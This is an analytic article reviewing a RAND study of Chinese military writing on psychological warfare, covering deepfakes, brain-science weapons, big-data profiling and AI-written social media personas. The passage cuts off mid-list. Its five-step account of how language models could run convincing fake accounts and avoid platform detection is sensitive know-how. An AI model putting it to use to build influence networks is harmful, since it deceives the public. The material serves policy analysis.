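# RAND's "Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare": What the Chinese Military Writes About AI, Deepfakes and Brain Science

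## The report and its evidence

*Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023) is a study by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in California. It examines how researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), think new technology could change psychological warfare, the use of information and other means to influence what an adversary's leaders and troops think and do. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which makes long-range comparisons of military power, sponsored the study. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finished the research in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the study does not discuss large language models. According to The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, it was published on June 1, 2023 and is 224 pages long.

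PLA researchers hope to combine advanced computing with brain science to eventually understand, or even predict, how foreign leaders make decisions. But most of the capabilities they describe would probably not change Chinese strategic behavior even if China built them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the larger danger is that Beijing will overestimate how well such tools work.

### Psychological warfare in PLA theory

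Chinese strategists believe that the outcome of modern war depends on information. They rank "information dominance" above dominance of the air or the sea because they think a commander without it can hardly organize forces to win the other two. Psychological warfare is the part of this contest that concerns how the enemy takes in and acts on information. The 2006 textbook *Science of Campaigns* describes two forms of attack: deceiving enemy commanders so that they make bad decisions, and wearing down their troops' morale with propaganda.

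In the early to mid 2000s, the PLA grouped psychological warfare with public opinion warfare and legal warfare under the name Three Warfares. Psychological warfare targets enemy decisionmakers and soldiers. Public opinion warfare uses the media to reach the wider enemy population and the international community, while legal warfare uses the law to justify China's actions and discredit the adversary's. The categories overlap, and some PLA writers still use "psychological warfare" to mean one of the other two. Online influence operations get most of the attention abroad, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a U.S. congressional commission that they generally fell under public opinion warfare. A study of psychological warfare in the PLA's sense therefore covers only part of what outsiders call Chinese influence operations.

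Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists five objectives:

- degrading the adversary's decisionmaking
- weakening its will to fight
- undermining public support for the war
- undermining its government from within
- supporting deterrence

The list is his own summary of PLA writings, taken from a separate book chapter. He finds that PLA authors broadly agree on these aims, which have changed little over the years, but disagree about how to pursue them.

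### The mind as a domain of war

Many of those disagreements concern a newer idea, the cognitive domain. PLA writers increasingly divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains. Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, describes the cognitive domain as the place where feelings, perceptions, beliefs and values exist and where people reason and make decisions. In PLA theory, the goal in every domain is to control it. In the cognitive domain that goal is "command of the mind", which is also the title of a 2014 book in which Zeng and his colleague Shi Haiming popularized the subject.

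The operations that serve this goal are called cognitive domain operations. In practice the term covers anything that affects how people perceive, judge and decide, from a doctored video to a beam of energy. No authoritative PLA text had defined it when Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote. The closest thing to a leading statement is a June 2020 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, by Guo Yunfei, then president of the Information Engineering University. The university belonged to the Strategic Support Force, the branch for space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare that existed from 2015 to 2024. Guo called the cognitive domain the "ultimate domain" of great power rivalry and wrote of acting directly on the brain to steer or even control emotion, motivation, judgment and behavior. But he also counted the drums and marching feet of ancient armies as early examples, so the concept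 continues psychological warfare under another name. Because of Guo's post, Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats the article as the dominant view within the Strategic Support Force, though not as a consensus.

Other writers mean something larger. Zeng writes about whole nations, and one tactic he proposes is cutting a people off from its historical memory so that it becomes open to new values. Guo's technologies, by contrast, act on individuals, at the level of a campaign or a single battle. Foreign analysts often describe cognitive domain operations as growing out of the Three Warfares, as in the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no authoritative Chinese account of how the two are related. According to the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences has since published a piece that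 gives the operations eight characteristics. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a 2025 study from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute on how the PLA envisages these operations, cites recent Japanese work that found no common definition of "cognitive warfare" worldwide either.

PLA writers take more interest in minds because they expect machines to do more of the fighting. They expect AI to bring "intelligentized" warfare, so fast and complicated that the side whose leaders can still judge well will hold a great advantage. A 2019 article in a PLA political journal also argues that once unmanned platforms make up the main combat force, battles will destroy machines more than people. The amount of destruction will then matter less as a measure of who is winning, so both sides will target the enemy's decisionmakers and the morale of its soldiers and civilians. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cannot tell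 whether PLA authors believe human decisions will really count for more or are responding to the prospect of better tools for influencing those decisions.

### How much came from the United States

The vocabulary is largely American. In 2001 the Pentagon sent Congress a report on "network centric warfare", the idea that forces connected by data links can fight as one. The report described a cognitive domain alongside the physical and information domains. Both Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019), in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute trace the PLA's concept to that document. A 2006 U.S. manual, Joint Publication 3-13 (the RAND text gives the number as 13-3), ranked the cognitive dimension the most important of the three. Early Chinese work on the subject, from about 2005, dealt with commanders' wartime decisions and gave the internet little weight. Beauchamp-Mustafaga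 observes that much of this work appears to draw on a single Chinese book about U.S. operations.

The second impulse was fear for the Communist Party's rule. Chinese strategists saw the "color revolutions", the uprisings that toppled governments in several former Soviet republics in the 2000s, and the later unrest in the Middle East as applications of American doctrine. The turning point seems to have been the Iranian protests of 2009, which they linked to social media. Zeng and Shi blamed the collapse of the Soviet Union on a long, quiet American campaign against Soviet minds. From 2013 to 2016, PLA authors wrote mostly about defending China against such campaigns. Around 2016, some began to discuss using the same methods on foreign populations in peacetime.

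Beauchamp-Mustafaga concludes that U.S. concepts drove the interest "in large part", and the timing and the borrowed terms support him. He also names a domestic cause. In late 2015 Xi Jinping embraced "all-domain operations", and at least some PLA researchers count the mind among the domains. The citations should also be discounted somewhat, because a Chinese researcher who wants support for a new idea has a strong incentive to present it as something the Americans already do.

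### The five-step process

The PLA has published no formal doctrine for planning a psychological operation, so Beauchamp-Mustafaga uses a five-step scheme from a 2016 book by Liao Dongsheng, one of the PLA's leading researchers in the field.

1. **Collection.** The attacker gathers information about the target and its surroundings and analyzes it.
2. **Content creation.** Specialists craft a message to suit that particular target.
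3. **Transmission.** The message travels by leaflet, loudspeaker, radio, television, text message or internet.
4. **Internal processing.** The target takes the message in and makes something of it.
5. **Feedback.** The attacker observes the target, compares the result with the intended effect, revises the message and tries again.

Western specialists would recognize most of this. The fourth step, influencing the target, is difficult because it happens in the target's mind. Zeng calls it the least controllable link in the chain, and a 2014 textbook from China's National Defense University omits it and lists four steps.

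Beauchamp-Mustafaga then matched five technologies to the five steps, based on how PLA authors propose to use each one. "Primary" marks the main intended use and "supporting" a secondary one.

| Technology | Collection | Content creation | Transmission | Internal processing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | Primary | Supporting | – | – | Primary |
| Brain imaging | Supporting | Supporting | – | Supporting | Primary |
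| Information processing (including deepfakes) | – | Primary | Supporting | – | – |
| Subliminal messaging | – | Supporting | Supporting | Primary | – |
| Cognitive modeling (computer simulation of how a target thinks) | – | Supporting | – | Primary | Supporting |

None of the five technologies is meant mainly for transmission, since PLA authors already have the internet for that. Two are meant mainly for the target's internal processing and two for feedback. Attackers have traditionally had to guess at both steps, which explains much of the appeal of brain science to these authors. However, the entries record one analyst's judgment of interest, based on published writings, so a technology can be rated "primary" even if no one has made it work.

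### Where the evidence comes from

The report uses public Chinese-language sources. Beauchamp-Mustafaga ranks military textbooks highest. These are the 2006 *Science of Campaigns*, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, and teaching books from 2013 and 2014 on information operations and the Three Warfares. Articles in military journals rank next, many of them by researchers at Zeng's and Guo's universities, followed by *PLA Daily*, patent filings, and newspaper and television reports of exercises.

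Beauchamp-Mustafaga weighed each source by the author's affiliation, the place of publication, government funding and the author's record in the field. For example, he set aside a 2020 article on AI in psychological warfare, though its title matched his subject exactly and he thought it might be interesting to read. Its author taught in the humanities college of Beijing Forestry University, had no earlier work on psychological warfare, acknowledged no state funding and had not published in a military or defense journal.

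The filter removes stray opinion, but the most authoritative sources still contain the least detail about the new technology. The cognitive domain appears once in the 2006 *Science of Campaigns* and in passing in the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*. The detailed proposals for reading or controlling brains come mainly from journal and newspaper articles by individual researchers. A 2019 National Defense University book, *New Technology for Psychological Warfare and Its Applications*, might have provided more authoritative detail, but it is not publicly available.

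State funding is also weak evidence of a decision to build anything. A science commission under China's top military body paid for a 2019 article on hijacking brain-computer interfaces, and for another article that year attacking earlier ideas of the first article's lead author as unscientific. Such funding shows only that someone thought a subject worth examining.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga also counted articles by keyword to show how interest has changed over time, and the totals are small. His *PLA Daily* chart for the Three Warfares and their components has a scale that goes up to 140 articles a year, with the peak in the early 2000s, when the PLA was developing the concept. The scale goes up to 50 for the cognitive domain and 12 for cognitive domain operations, supposedly the organizing idea of the whole field. Twelve a year is at most one article a month in a daily newspaper. Coverage of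 cognitive domain operations did rise, but a few enthusiastic contributors could account for the increase.

PLA-affiliated articles on subliminal messaging, the attempt to influence people with signals too faint or brief to notice, peaked in 2013. In August of that year, researchers working under one grant published six articles in a single issue of the journal *National Defense Technology*. The grant's title concerned instilling "core values" in the PLA's own soldiers, so the peak is weak evidence of plans to use the technique against an enemy.

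The evidence closest to practice mostly shows older methods. In 2018 state television reported on what is probably the PLA's only experimental psychological warfare unit. Its methods included dropping leaflets from drones, firing them from homemade launchers, and driving vehicles that broadcast folk songs and propaganda in local dialects. In a 2020 urban warfare drill, soldiers used a small drone to scatter leaflets before they seized a building. The patents that mention psychological warfare mostly concern defense or existing equipment such as aircraft and leaflet dispensers. A 2017 filing on adding the cognitive domain to combat simulation is one of the few that relate to the newer ideas.

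### What the evidence can show

Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledges most of these problems. He regards no single source as authoritative and claims only that together they give the broad outline of PLA thinking. He did not check whether any of the technologies would work. He relied on public documents, which do not cover secret programs, so the real effort may be larger than the published one. He tried to reduce that risk by comparing different kinds of sources and adding foreign government and press reports, but these checks would not reveal a program that nobody has disclosed.

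Beauchamp-Mustafaga opens with an episode that shows how hard it is to confirm even a public claim. In November 2020 Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, reportedly said that Chinese troops had used a microwave weapon to drive Indian soldiers off disputed hilltops in the Himalayas, and that within 15 minutes the soldiers were vomiting and unable to stand. The Indian army said the story was baseless, and an Indian military official called it Chinese psychological warfare. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not establish whether the attack happened. He notes that Jin later brought up "weather weapons" after floods in central China, which makes Jin a less credible source.

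Much of the literature is also hard to interpret because it describes what the United States is supposedly doing. Some of these descriptions are wrong. In one case, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that Chinese authors had credited a 2016 U.S. Army manual with a focus on the cognitive domain that it does not have, apparently because they had relied on other PLA writers. It is harder to tell whether such accounts reveal Chinese intentions. A 2017 article on U.S. "strategic psychological warfare" first warns against foreign ideas and then urges China to design and spread its own concepts, which suggests that at least some authors study the threat to copy it. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that China has in the past researched weapons only to understand them, citing a history of its neutron bomb program.

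"Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare" says that much of this literature reads as much like an "internal marketing pitch" as like serious research. The Chinese writers had reasons to compete for funding: slower economic growth threatened military budgets, the new Strategic Support Force needed missions of its own, and psychological warfare fitted poorly into the PLA's increasingly quantitative planning. For example, when the military scientist He Fuchu argued for investment in biotechnology in 2015, he wrote that intercontinental missiles had reached the limit of their range and speed, although the PLA was developing an improved one at the time.

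Beauchamp-Mustafaga says he cannot tell whether the boldest writers are the mainstream of the PLA or outliers competing for resources. There is some evidence for each view. Guo ran a military university, and the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* contains a passage on future weapons that might control a target's behavior. But Liao, who holds a senior post at the Academy of Military Sciences, devoted most of a 2021 article on "advanced technologies" to radio, television and print, including leaflets that an aircraft could produce in midair.

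Later evidence favors the cautious reading. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, an interview with Takagi (2026) on the defense website War on the Rocks, describes his study of military theory essays that *PLA Daily* ran in 2023 and 2024. AI came up throughout the essays, but mostly for practical work such as tracking the battlefield, supporting commanders' decisions and guiding unmanned weapons. The essayists discussed cognitive domain operations chiefly as a means of mass persuasion. Takagi judged that schemes to manipulate senior leaders directly "remain largely theoretical". He was reading the same newspaper that supplied many of RAND's counts, so his finding cannot rule out secret work either. But it suggests that by the end of 2024, three years after Beauchamp-Mustafaga finished his research, the most ambitious ideas were still not central to what the PLA says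 in public.

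## Deepfakes, synthetic voices and social media manipulation

Faking a video or a voice is much easier than predicting a foreign leader's decisions, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga found "strong evidence" that the PLA had already developed and used tools for manipulating information. He could not tell whether it intended them for psychological warfare. Manipulated content means text, sound, images or video altered or invented to mislead.

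### What PLA researchers asked for

The PLA was interested in fake content before AI could generate it. By 2005 its researchers were writing about "synthetic information", false content built partly from genuine material. In 2011 a group at the National University of Defense Technology proposed making videos that imitated enemy leaders. In 2021 Liao Dongsheng and his coauthors offered an American precedent, writing that the United States had doctored a Haitian leader's speech in 1995 to show an overwhelming number of warplanes.

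The most practical request came from Base 311, the PLA's only publicly known operational unit for psychological warfare. The base is in Fujian, across from Taiwan, and for most of its history directed propaganda at the island. In October 2018, its researchers published an article on the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need. They called for faster research on software for releasing propaganda on social platforms in real time, on voice synthesis, and on using big data to track trends in online sentiment. Together, these tools would let a small staff see what people were angry about, produce material on the subject and post it before the mood changed. The article deserves more weight than a university paper because it came from the unit that would use the tools.

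*The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023) describes another 2018 article from the base, probably a how-to guide for manipulating Facebook. It advises operators to join an existing online community, take part in harmless conversations without drawing attention, and introduce the political message only when the time is right.

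Two 2020 articles in *China Military Science*, the PLA's most authoritative journal, covered deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries made with AI. The writers discussed putting one person's face on another's body, changing the expression on a real face, generating a nonexistent person's face, and synthesizing or swapping voices. They saw the main advantages over older methods as being cheaper, faster and requiring little skill. Amateurs were already making many such videos with free, open-source software.

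One of the articles named generative adversarial networks among the main supporting technologies. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, and an adversarial system trains two of them against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, such as a face. The discriminator receives both these images and real photographs, and estimates the probability that each one is real. After every round, training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. The generated faces gradually become more like photographs. In theory, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than assign every picture a probability of one half. This may be one reason detection is hard, since a forger can use a good detector as the discriminator for the next generator.

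In 2020, the PLA writers still considered creating new faces and fitting synthetic speech into existing video to be unsolved problems. Commercial software has since largely solved both. The writers also expected fakes of the whole body and, eventually, "virtual person synthesis". But most of the Chinese deepfake research that Beauchamp-Mustafaga found was about defending against fakes, and only some authors acknowledged that China could use them to attack.

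### What the PLA was doing at the time

The PLA exercises Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes used leaflet drones and loudspeaker vehicles, but no fake videos or synthetic voices. He thought the methods in PLA textbooks had not changed dramatically from those U.S. forces used in Iraq in 2003. A 2013 textbook lists battlefield shouting, leaflets carried by balloon or sea, radio, television, special aircraft and the internet. The air force reportedly had at least three psychological warfare planes of a type first reported in 2013, and the army had an armored vehicle with loudspeakers.

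The evidence of real use comes from the internet. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote that there was "immense evidence" that the PLA, and specifically Base 311, led China's manipulation of foreign social media. He said little more about it because he classed most of this activity as public opinion warfare. The best-known case is Taiwan's November 2018 election. Taiwan's government accused the Strategic Support Force, which then controlled Base 311, of creating fake accounts and spreading false news. The base's article on equipment, published the month before the election, mentioned platforms popular in Taiwan.

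That is suggestive, but Taiwan published no specific evidence for the accusation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga was more careful in his 2024 testimony to Congress's U.S.-China commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*. He called the PLA "almost certainly" one of many Chinese bodies involved, and said outsiders had a very limited understanding of its part because investigators can rarely trace an operation to a particular organization. The claim that Base 311 leads the whole effort therefore seems too strong for the public record.

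Lasers are the other capability for which he found strong evidence of use. Since 2018, the United States has accused Chinese forces of dazzling its pilots near Djibouti and over the East China Sea, and Australia has made similar complaints. He found no PLA article about these incidents, but he took them as a sign that the PLA may put some of the odder ideas in its literature into practice once they become feasible.

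### Staff, languages, money and standing

Even where the technology exists, the PLA may lack people who can use it. Its psychological warfare researchers have complained about this for years. One group wrote in 2010 that very few people in political work, the branch that includes psychological warfare, could do research in modern psychology or systems engineering. In 2021, Liao was still asking for people with skills in translation, big data and new media.

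The most serious shortage in passing as a foreigner online is language skills. Liang Xiaobo, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, has published at least ten articles on the subject since 2013. In 2018 he and a coauthor wrote that China's military language education had "seriously lagged behind" its operations abroad. The PLA does not seem to have made this a priority. In 2017 it merged its foreign languages university into the Information Engineering University, and its linguists appear to work mostly on hacking and reconnaissance. Russia, by contrast, could draw on many people with near-native English when it interfered in the 2016 U.S. election.

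Translation would solve only part of the problem. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that covert Chinese propaganda about the 2019 Hong Kong protests was generally ineffective, and that PLA researchers write little about understanding foreign cultures. Marcellino and colleagues add that China's internet censorship has made this worse by cutting its propagandists off from everyday life on American platforms. Liang hoped that machines would make up for these weaknesses. In 2019 he predicted software that could imitate a real person's voice, manner of speaking and emotions so well that ordinary people would find it hard to resist. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suspects that Liang turned to AI partly because he did not expect Base 311 to get the linguists it needed.

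The funding for this research is hard to judge. Most of the psychological warfare research with a named sponsor was funded by the National Social Science Fund, a government fund outside the PLA. In 2016 the fund gave a researcher at a PLA political institute a grant to study how big data affects the spread of psychological warfare information. No published work acknowledges the grant, which could mean that the results are secret or that the research produced none.

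Psychological warfare also has weak standing inside the PLA. Chinese planners try to calculate what each part of a force contributes to victory, but nobody has a good way to measure a change of mind. A 2016 National Defense University book on evaluating combat capability omits psychological warfare. That year, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences warned in *PLA Daily* that political work could lose its role in war unless it became part of the networks used to run combat.

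This encourages people to relabel old work. In another 2016 *PLA Daily* article, the author told the Airborne Corps that radio and leaflets were outdated and that it should adopt cognitive domain operations. The author mentioned big data and virtual simulation, but much of the advice was familiar: keep the troops psychologically healthy, resist enemy propaganda and train better people.

### How language models could help

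ChatGPT, released after Beauchamp-Mustafaga had finished his research, addressed the PLA's language problem more directly than deepfakes could. Marcellino and colleagues argue that earlier tools mostly improved the message, for example with a more convincing video, whereas a large language model can make the fake account itself more believable by supplying everyday conversation. They worry most about astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to give the impression that many ordinary people hold an opinion.

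Their account of how this would work can be set out in five steps:

1. A developer trains a model on a huge body of text to predict the next word. The model picks up slang, regional expressions and cultural references along the way.
2. Operators adapt it to the people they want to imitate. Five sample posts in the prompt can improve the results dramatically, and about 100 labeled examples may be enough to fine-tune a model for a particular type of person.
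3. They give each account a life, with hobbies, a family and generated photographs to match.
4. The model writes posts and answers other users. Most of what it writes is about sports, restaurants or the dog, and only occasionally does it offer a political opinion.
5. Models may also decide when each account should post and coordinate the accounts with one another.

Steps 1 and 2 reduce the need for fluent staff. An officer with poor English could ask a model for posts in the voice of racing fans from the American South and get plausible ones. Steps 3 to 5 reduce the need for staff of any kind, since an operation can add a thousand accounts without hiring more writers. The same changes make the accounts harder to find. Platforms have often caught Chinese networks because many accounts published the same text, and readers in Taiwan have noticed posts in the mainland's simplified characters.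 A model can word every post differently and write in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Step 4 closely resembles what the Base 311 researchers recommended for Facebook in 2018, except that they had to rely on people.

Li Bicheng designed something similar before the technology was ready. Li spent most of his career at PLA research institutions, and in 2019 he wrote an article with a researcher from Base 311. They complained that China's automated posts took no account of personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. In their design, a command center sends the system a report on public opinion and an order about how to shift it. The system picks a writing model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone, and generates posts with a consistent character. It then chooses its timing and methods based on how opinion is moving, publishes the posts, and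 coordinates several artificial personas. Language models can now write such posts well, and they could probably help with much of the rest.

RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) calls Li Bicheng "the ultimate insider". He now teaches at Huaqiao University and no longer claims a PLA affiliation, but he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues examined his work in a 183-page RAND study, *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying* (2024). They date China's early experiments with manipulating foreign social media to 2017 and 2018, and say it fully embraced the practice from 2019.

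The Washington Times (2024) reported the study as evidence that the PLA was already conducting three types of operations against the United States and that AI had greatly increased their impact. RAND made a milder claim in its newsletter, *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), that China's results had been limited so far but generative AI could improve them dramatically. Li's articles are good evidence of what some people close to the PLA wanted, but they do not establish that anyone built his system.

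Marcellino and colleagues also recognize that a believable account may not persuade anyone. The operator still has to create the accounts and find a message that appeals to people, and the Communist Party makes finding that message harder. Even China's covert campaigns tend to repeat its domestic propaganda. Officials may fear punishment if a model departs from the Party's line, but keeping to that line will make the model sound less like an ordinary American or Taiwanese person.

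PLA writers began to take notice of ChatGPT in about March 2023, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony. In April, researchers at a state-owned defense electronics company wrote that bots with personalities and political leanings would be more influential and better hidden than fake accounts run by people. They also thought Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT. In much of the PLA literature he surveyed, writers worried about what the United States might do to China with such tools.

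As of February 2024, he had no direct evidence that the PLA itself had adopted generative AI for influence operations. Researchers from the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have supported such work, had published relatively little on it. He still thought the PLA could adopt it whenever it chose, since even the original ChatGPT would have been good enough.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

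The strongest later evidence comes from procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users would search the library by keyword or description, replace the faces or heads of people in videos, and generate whole scenes with sound. The PLA was specifying a product for someone to build, which goes well beyond the general interest shown in the 2020 articles.

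Other requests fit the older pattern of defense and domestic control. The PLA sought a detection system with four models and three sets of test data. It also wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. In one request, such equipment would work with translating loudspeakers, public-address drones and vehicle-mounted speakers, so at least some buyers saw deepfakes as an addition to loudspeaker equipment. For influence operations more broadly, the PLA asked for a language model system to collect and analyze information about targets across the internet, and for a platform to simulate how messages spread through social networks.

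A request does not show that the PLA bought the system, that it worked or that anyone used it. Many of the requests involved small budgets, which suggests experiments. Outsiders cannot easily check the requests, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the citations. Still, the requests are some evidence that PLA interest in deepfakes went beyond talk and beyond defense. The technical gap has also narrowed. Probasco and colleagues describe China as competitive with the United States in large language models.

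It is less clear who would operate such a system. China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024 and turned the department that ran Base 311 into a new Cyberspace Force. The base presumably moved with the department, though it could have returned to the political work system, which controlled it before the Strategic Support Force existed.

### What other Chinese operations have achieved

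Most known uses of AI in Chinese influence operations involve organizations other than the PLA, or networks that nobody has publicly tied to it. The state broadcaster CGTN uses AI-generated presenters in videos about the decline of American society, according to The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* (2025). The same article wrongly attributes RAND's phrase "social-media manipulation 3.0" to PLA writings.

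Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* describes an operation that OpenAI uncovered and thought was probably Chinese. The operators used OpenAI's models to write short posts in English and Chinese for TikTok, X, Facebook and Reddit. The table lists this operation with three earlier cases from Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony.

| Operation | Who ran it | What AI produced | Audience response |
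|---|---|---|---|
| Images on Western platforms from about March 2023 | Suspected Chinese accounts, according to Microsoft | Pictures | More engagement from real users than earlier material |
| "Shadow Play", a YouTube campaign exposed in December 2023 | A pro-China network | Voiceovers and probably thumbnails | An unusually large audience |
| Videos attacking Taiwan's president before the January 2024 election | The Ministry of State Security, according to Taiwanese officials | Voiceovers and fake hosts | Little traction |
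| Posts written with OpenAI's models | Probably Chinese actors, according to OpenAI | Short posts | Replies from the operators' own fake accounts |

Views and engagement show that people saw or reacted to the material, but not that it changed what they think. These figures can also be false. RAND noted that more than half a million Facebook users followed at least one account in a pro-Beijing network that Meta exposed in 2023, but the network had used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil to increase its reach. The best assessment of influence is of Taiwan's 2020 election, which took place before language models were widely available. Researchers concluded that China had a minimal effect on the result, although its efforts seem to have worsened political and social divisions.

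The forecast of much larger networks has not clearly come true either. Odessa Journal reports an analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese bot networks in which the median volume and frequency of posts fell by about half between 2024 and 2026. Each group behind the networks kept between 5,000 and 11,000 fake accounts active. Original posts with images doubled among the pro-Chinese accounts, and AI generated a significant share of the images. The operators seem to have used AI to make better posts rather than more of them, perhaps to avoid automatic moderation. But researchers can count only the accounts they recognize as fake, so their figures would miss the best imitations of ordinary users.

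## Brain science, big data and predicting an adversary's decisions

Deepfakes and fake accounts change what a person sees. Some PLA researchers want to know how the person's mind will respond, and a few want to control the response directly. Between 2017 and 2020, several of them, including Zeng Huafeng and Guo Yunfei, sorted the military uses of brain science into four categories:

- reading the brain, or extracting information such as emotions, images and speech from it
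- controlling the brain, or using outside stimuli such as electricity and magnetism to disrupt or steer it
- strengthening the brain, or improving the attention, memory and stress tolerance of China's own soldiers
- resembling the brain, or building chips and robots that process information the way neurons do (Zeng writes instead about machines that soldiers steer by thought)

Strengthening and resembling concern China's own troops and equipment. Only reading and controlling would be used on an enemy.

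### Reading the brain

PLA authors write most often about two instruments, the electroencephalogram (EEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An EEG records the faint electrical activity of neurons near the brain's surface through electrodes on the scalp. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes in active parts of the brain. A 2016 article from the Information Engineering University explains how an EEG might identify an emotion. Researchers record people in known emotional states, then compare a new recording with those reference patterns. The authors thought this method could show whether propaganda was having its intended effect. Guo went further, citing a 2019 study that turned brain signals into speech and experiments that reconstructed the images a person was looking at.

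These methods need a subject who cooperates or cannot refuse. An EEG requires electrodes on the head, and fMRI requires a person to lie still inside a large magnet. Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out that the equipment cannot be used secretly or from a distance, and he found no PLA text that explains how to use it on a foreign leader. The more practical proposals involve people already under the PLA's control. A 2013 article from the PLA's Third Military Medical University suggested brain imaging to match recruits with jobs. In 2015, a group that included a researcher from the arms maker Norinco wrote that EEG could help "monitor people's thinking", but their example was the interrogation of prisoners of war.

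Even a remote scanner that could detect a president's fear would not show whether that fear would lead to a retreat or a first strike.

### Controlling the brain

Guo wrote that outside signals might make enemy soldiers change orders or drop their weapons. In 2019, two researchers from a state-owned defense electronics company imagined "brain hackers" making foreign leaders order their own side to give up. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no evidence of a device that can do anything like this. Most of the technologies that PLA authors list under brain control are older nonlethal weapons, which hurt, dazzle or disorient people.

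The vocabulary is also confusing. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* uses "brain control" to mean persuading the people of Taiwan to capitulate and even welcome an invading army, which requires no device.

| Technology | What PLA authors say it can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microwaves | Disrupt the nerves or leave soldiers unable to fight | An unconfirmed claim of use on the Indian border |
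| Sound | Resonate with the brain or organs, so that people vomit or pass out within seconds | Animal tests, patents and a Chinese device for crowd control |
| Lasers | Dazzle pilots, drivers and snipers; stimulate nerves to cause pain or fainting | U.S. and Australian complaints of dazzling; no reported use against nerves |
| Subliminal messages | Change attitudes and behavior without the target noticing | Articles and a withdrawn patent application |

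The laser evidence is the strongest. A dazzled pilot may become frightened or turn away, but the laser affects the pilot's eyes and doesn't change their beliefs. China has joined a treaty that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.

Two master's theses at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences reported tests of loud noise on guinea pigs in 2015 and on miniature pigs in 2017. PLA Navy researchers wrote in 2020 that China already had sonic weapons for enforcing its maritime claims. But Liao Dongsheng, who is generally enthusiastic about such weapons, admitted in 2021 that infrasound weapons, which use sound too low to hear, still had "a long way to go".

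The microwave claim comes from Jin Canrong, the Beijing professor whose account of Indian soldiers vomiting on Himalayan hilltops appeared in The Times of London. According to Scroll.in's *Indian government denies reports that Chinese used microwave weapons in Ladakh*, Jin said Chinese troops fired from the foot of the hills and turned the mountaintop "into a microwave oven". He presented this as a clever way to take the ground without breaking the two countries' rule against live fire. Scroll.in noted that The Times did not explain how he could have known this.

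The Indian Army issued its denial on Twitter on November 17, 2020, the day after the article appeared, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. NDTV reported that the army also said it still controlled the high ground, which contradicts Jin's claim that the soldiers fled and China retook the hills. VOA's *Was a Chinese Microwave Weapon Used Against Indian troops?* rated the story "unsubstantiated". India had an obvious reason to deny a humiliating retreat, so its denial alone doesn't prove the story false. But the story relies on a professor with no known access to the operation, and it is poor evidence that China has used such a weapon. Even if it were true, microwaves of this kind work by heating tissue, so the soldiers would have left because they were in pain.

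Subliminal messaging is the only technology in the table that is supposed to change what people think. PLA authors describe hiding images in video, making a recording too quiet to hear, or covering speech with music. A 2021 *PLA Daily* article suggested that frequent hidden cultural images in popular videos might make young viewers more inclined toward certain social values. It also claimed that subliminal sound could make enemy soldiers temporarily unable to act. Base 311 included the technique in its 2018 list of equipment needs, so interest extended beyond universities. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the technique's scientific basis "highly uncertain", and an attacker would still have to get the doctored video or recording in front of the right person.

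### Profiling with big data

Behavioral data is much easier to collect from a distance than brain data. In a 2016 article in *China Military Science*, two researchers at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute wrote that the greatest difficulty in psychological warfare was not knowing what the enemy was thinking. They proposed storing large amounts of political, economic, military and psychological data in peacetime. Before a war, analysts would use it to predict the attitudes of the enemy's government and public, how large a war the public would tolerate, and what it expected its leaders to do.

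The authors conceded that it was hard to know each individual's heart but said that big data could reveal trends across a population. Finding such trends is a far more modest goal than predicting one leader's choice. Most of their concrete proposals, such as using soldiers' browsing habits to personalize their political education, concerned the PLA itself.

A 2019 article from the National University of Defense Technology dealt with feedback, the last step of a psychological operation. Its authors, two graduate students in military psychology and a data engineer, wanted to measure whether an operation was working while it was still under way. They described three stages:

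1. The attacker monitors the enemy's internet, phones and public services, and gathers records of travel, communications, finances and troop movements. It also slips questionnaires onto the enemy's websites, disguised as opinion polls or prize offers.
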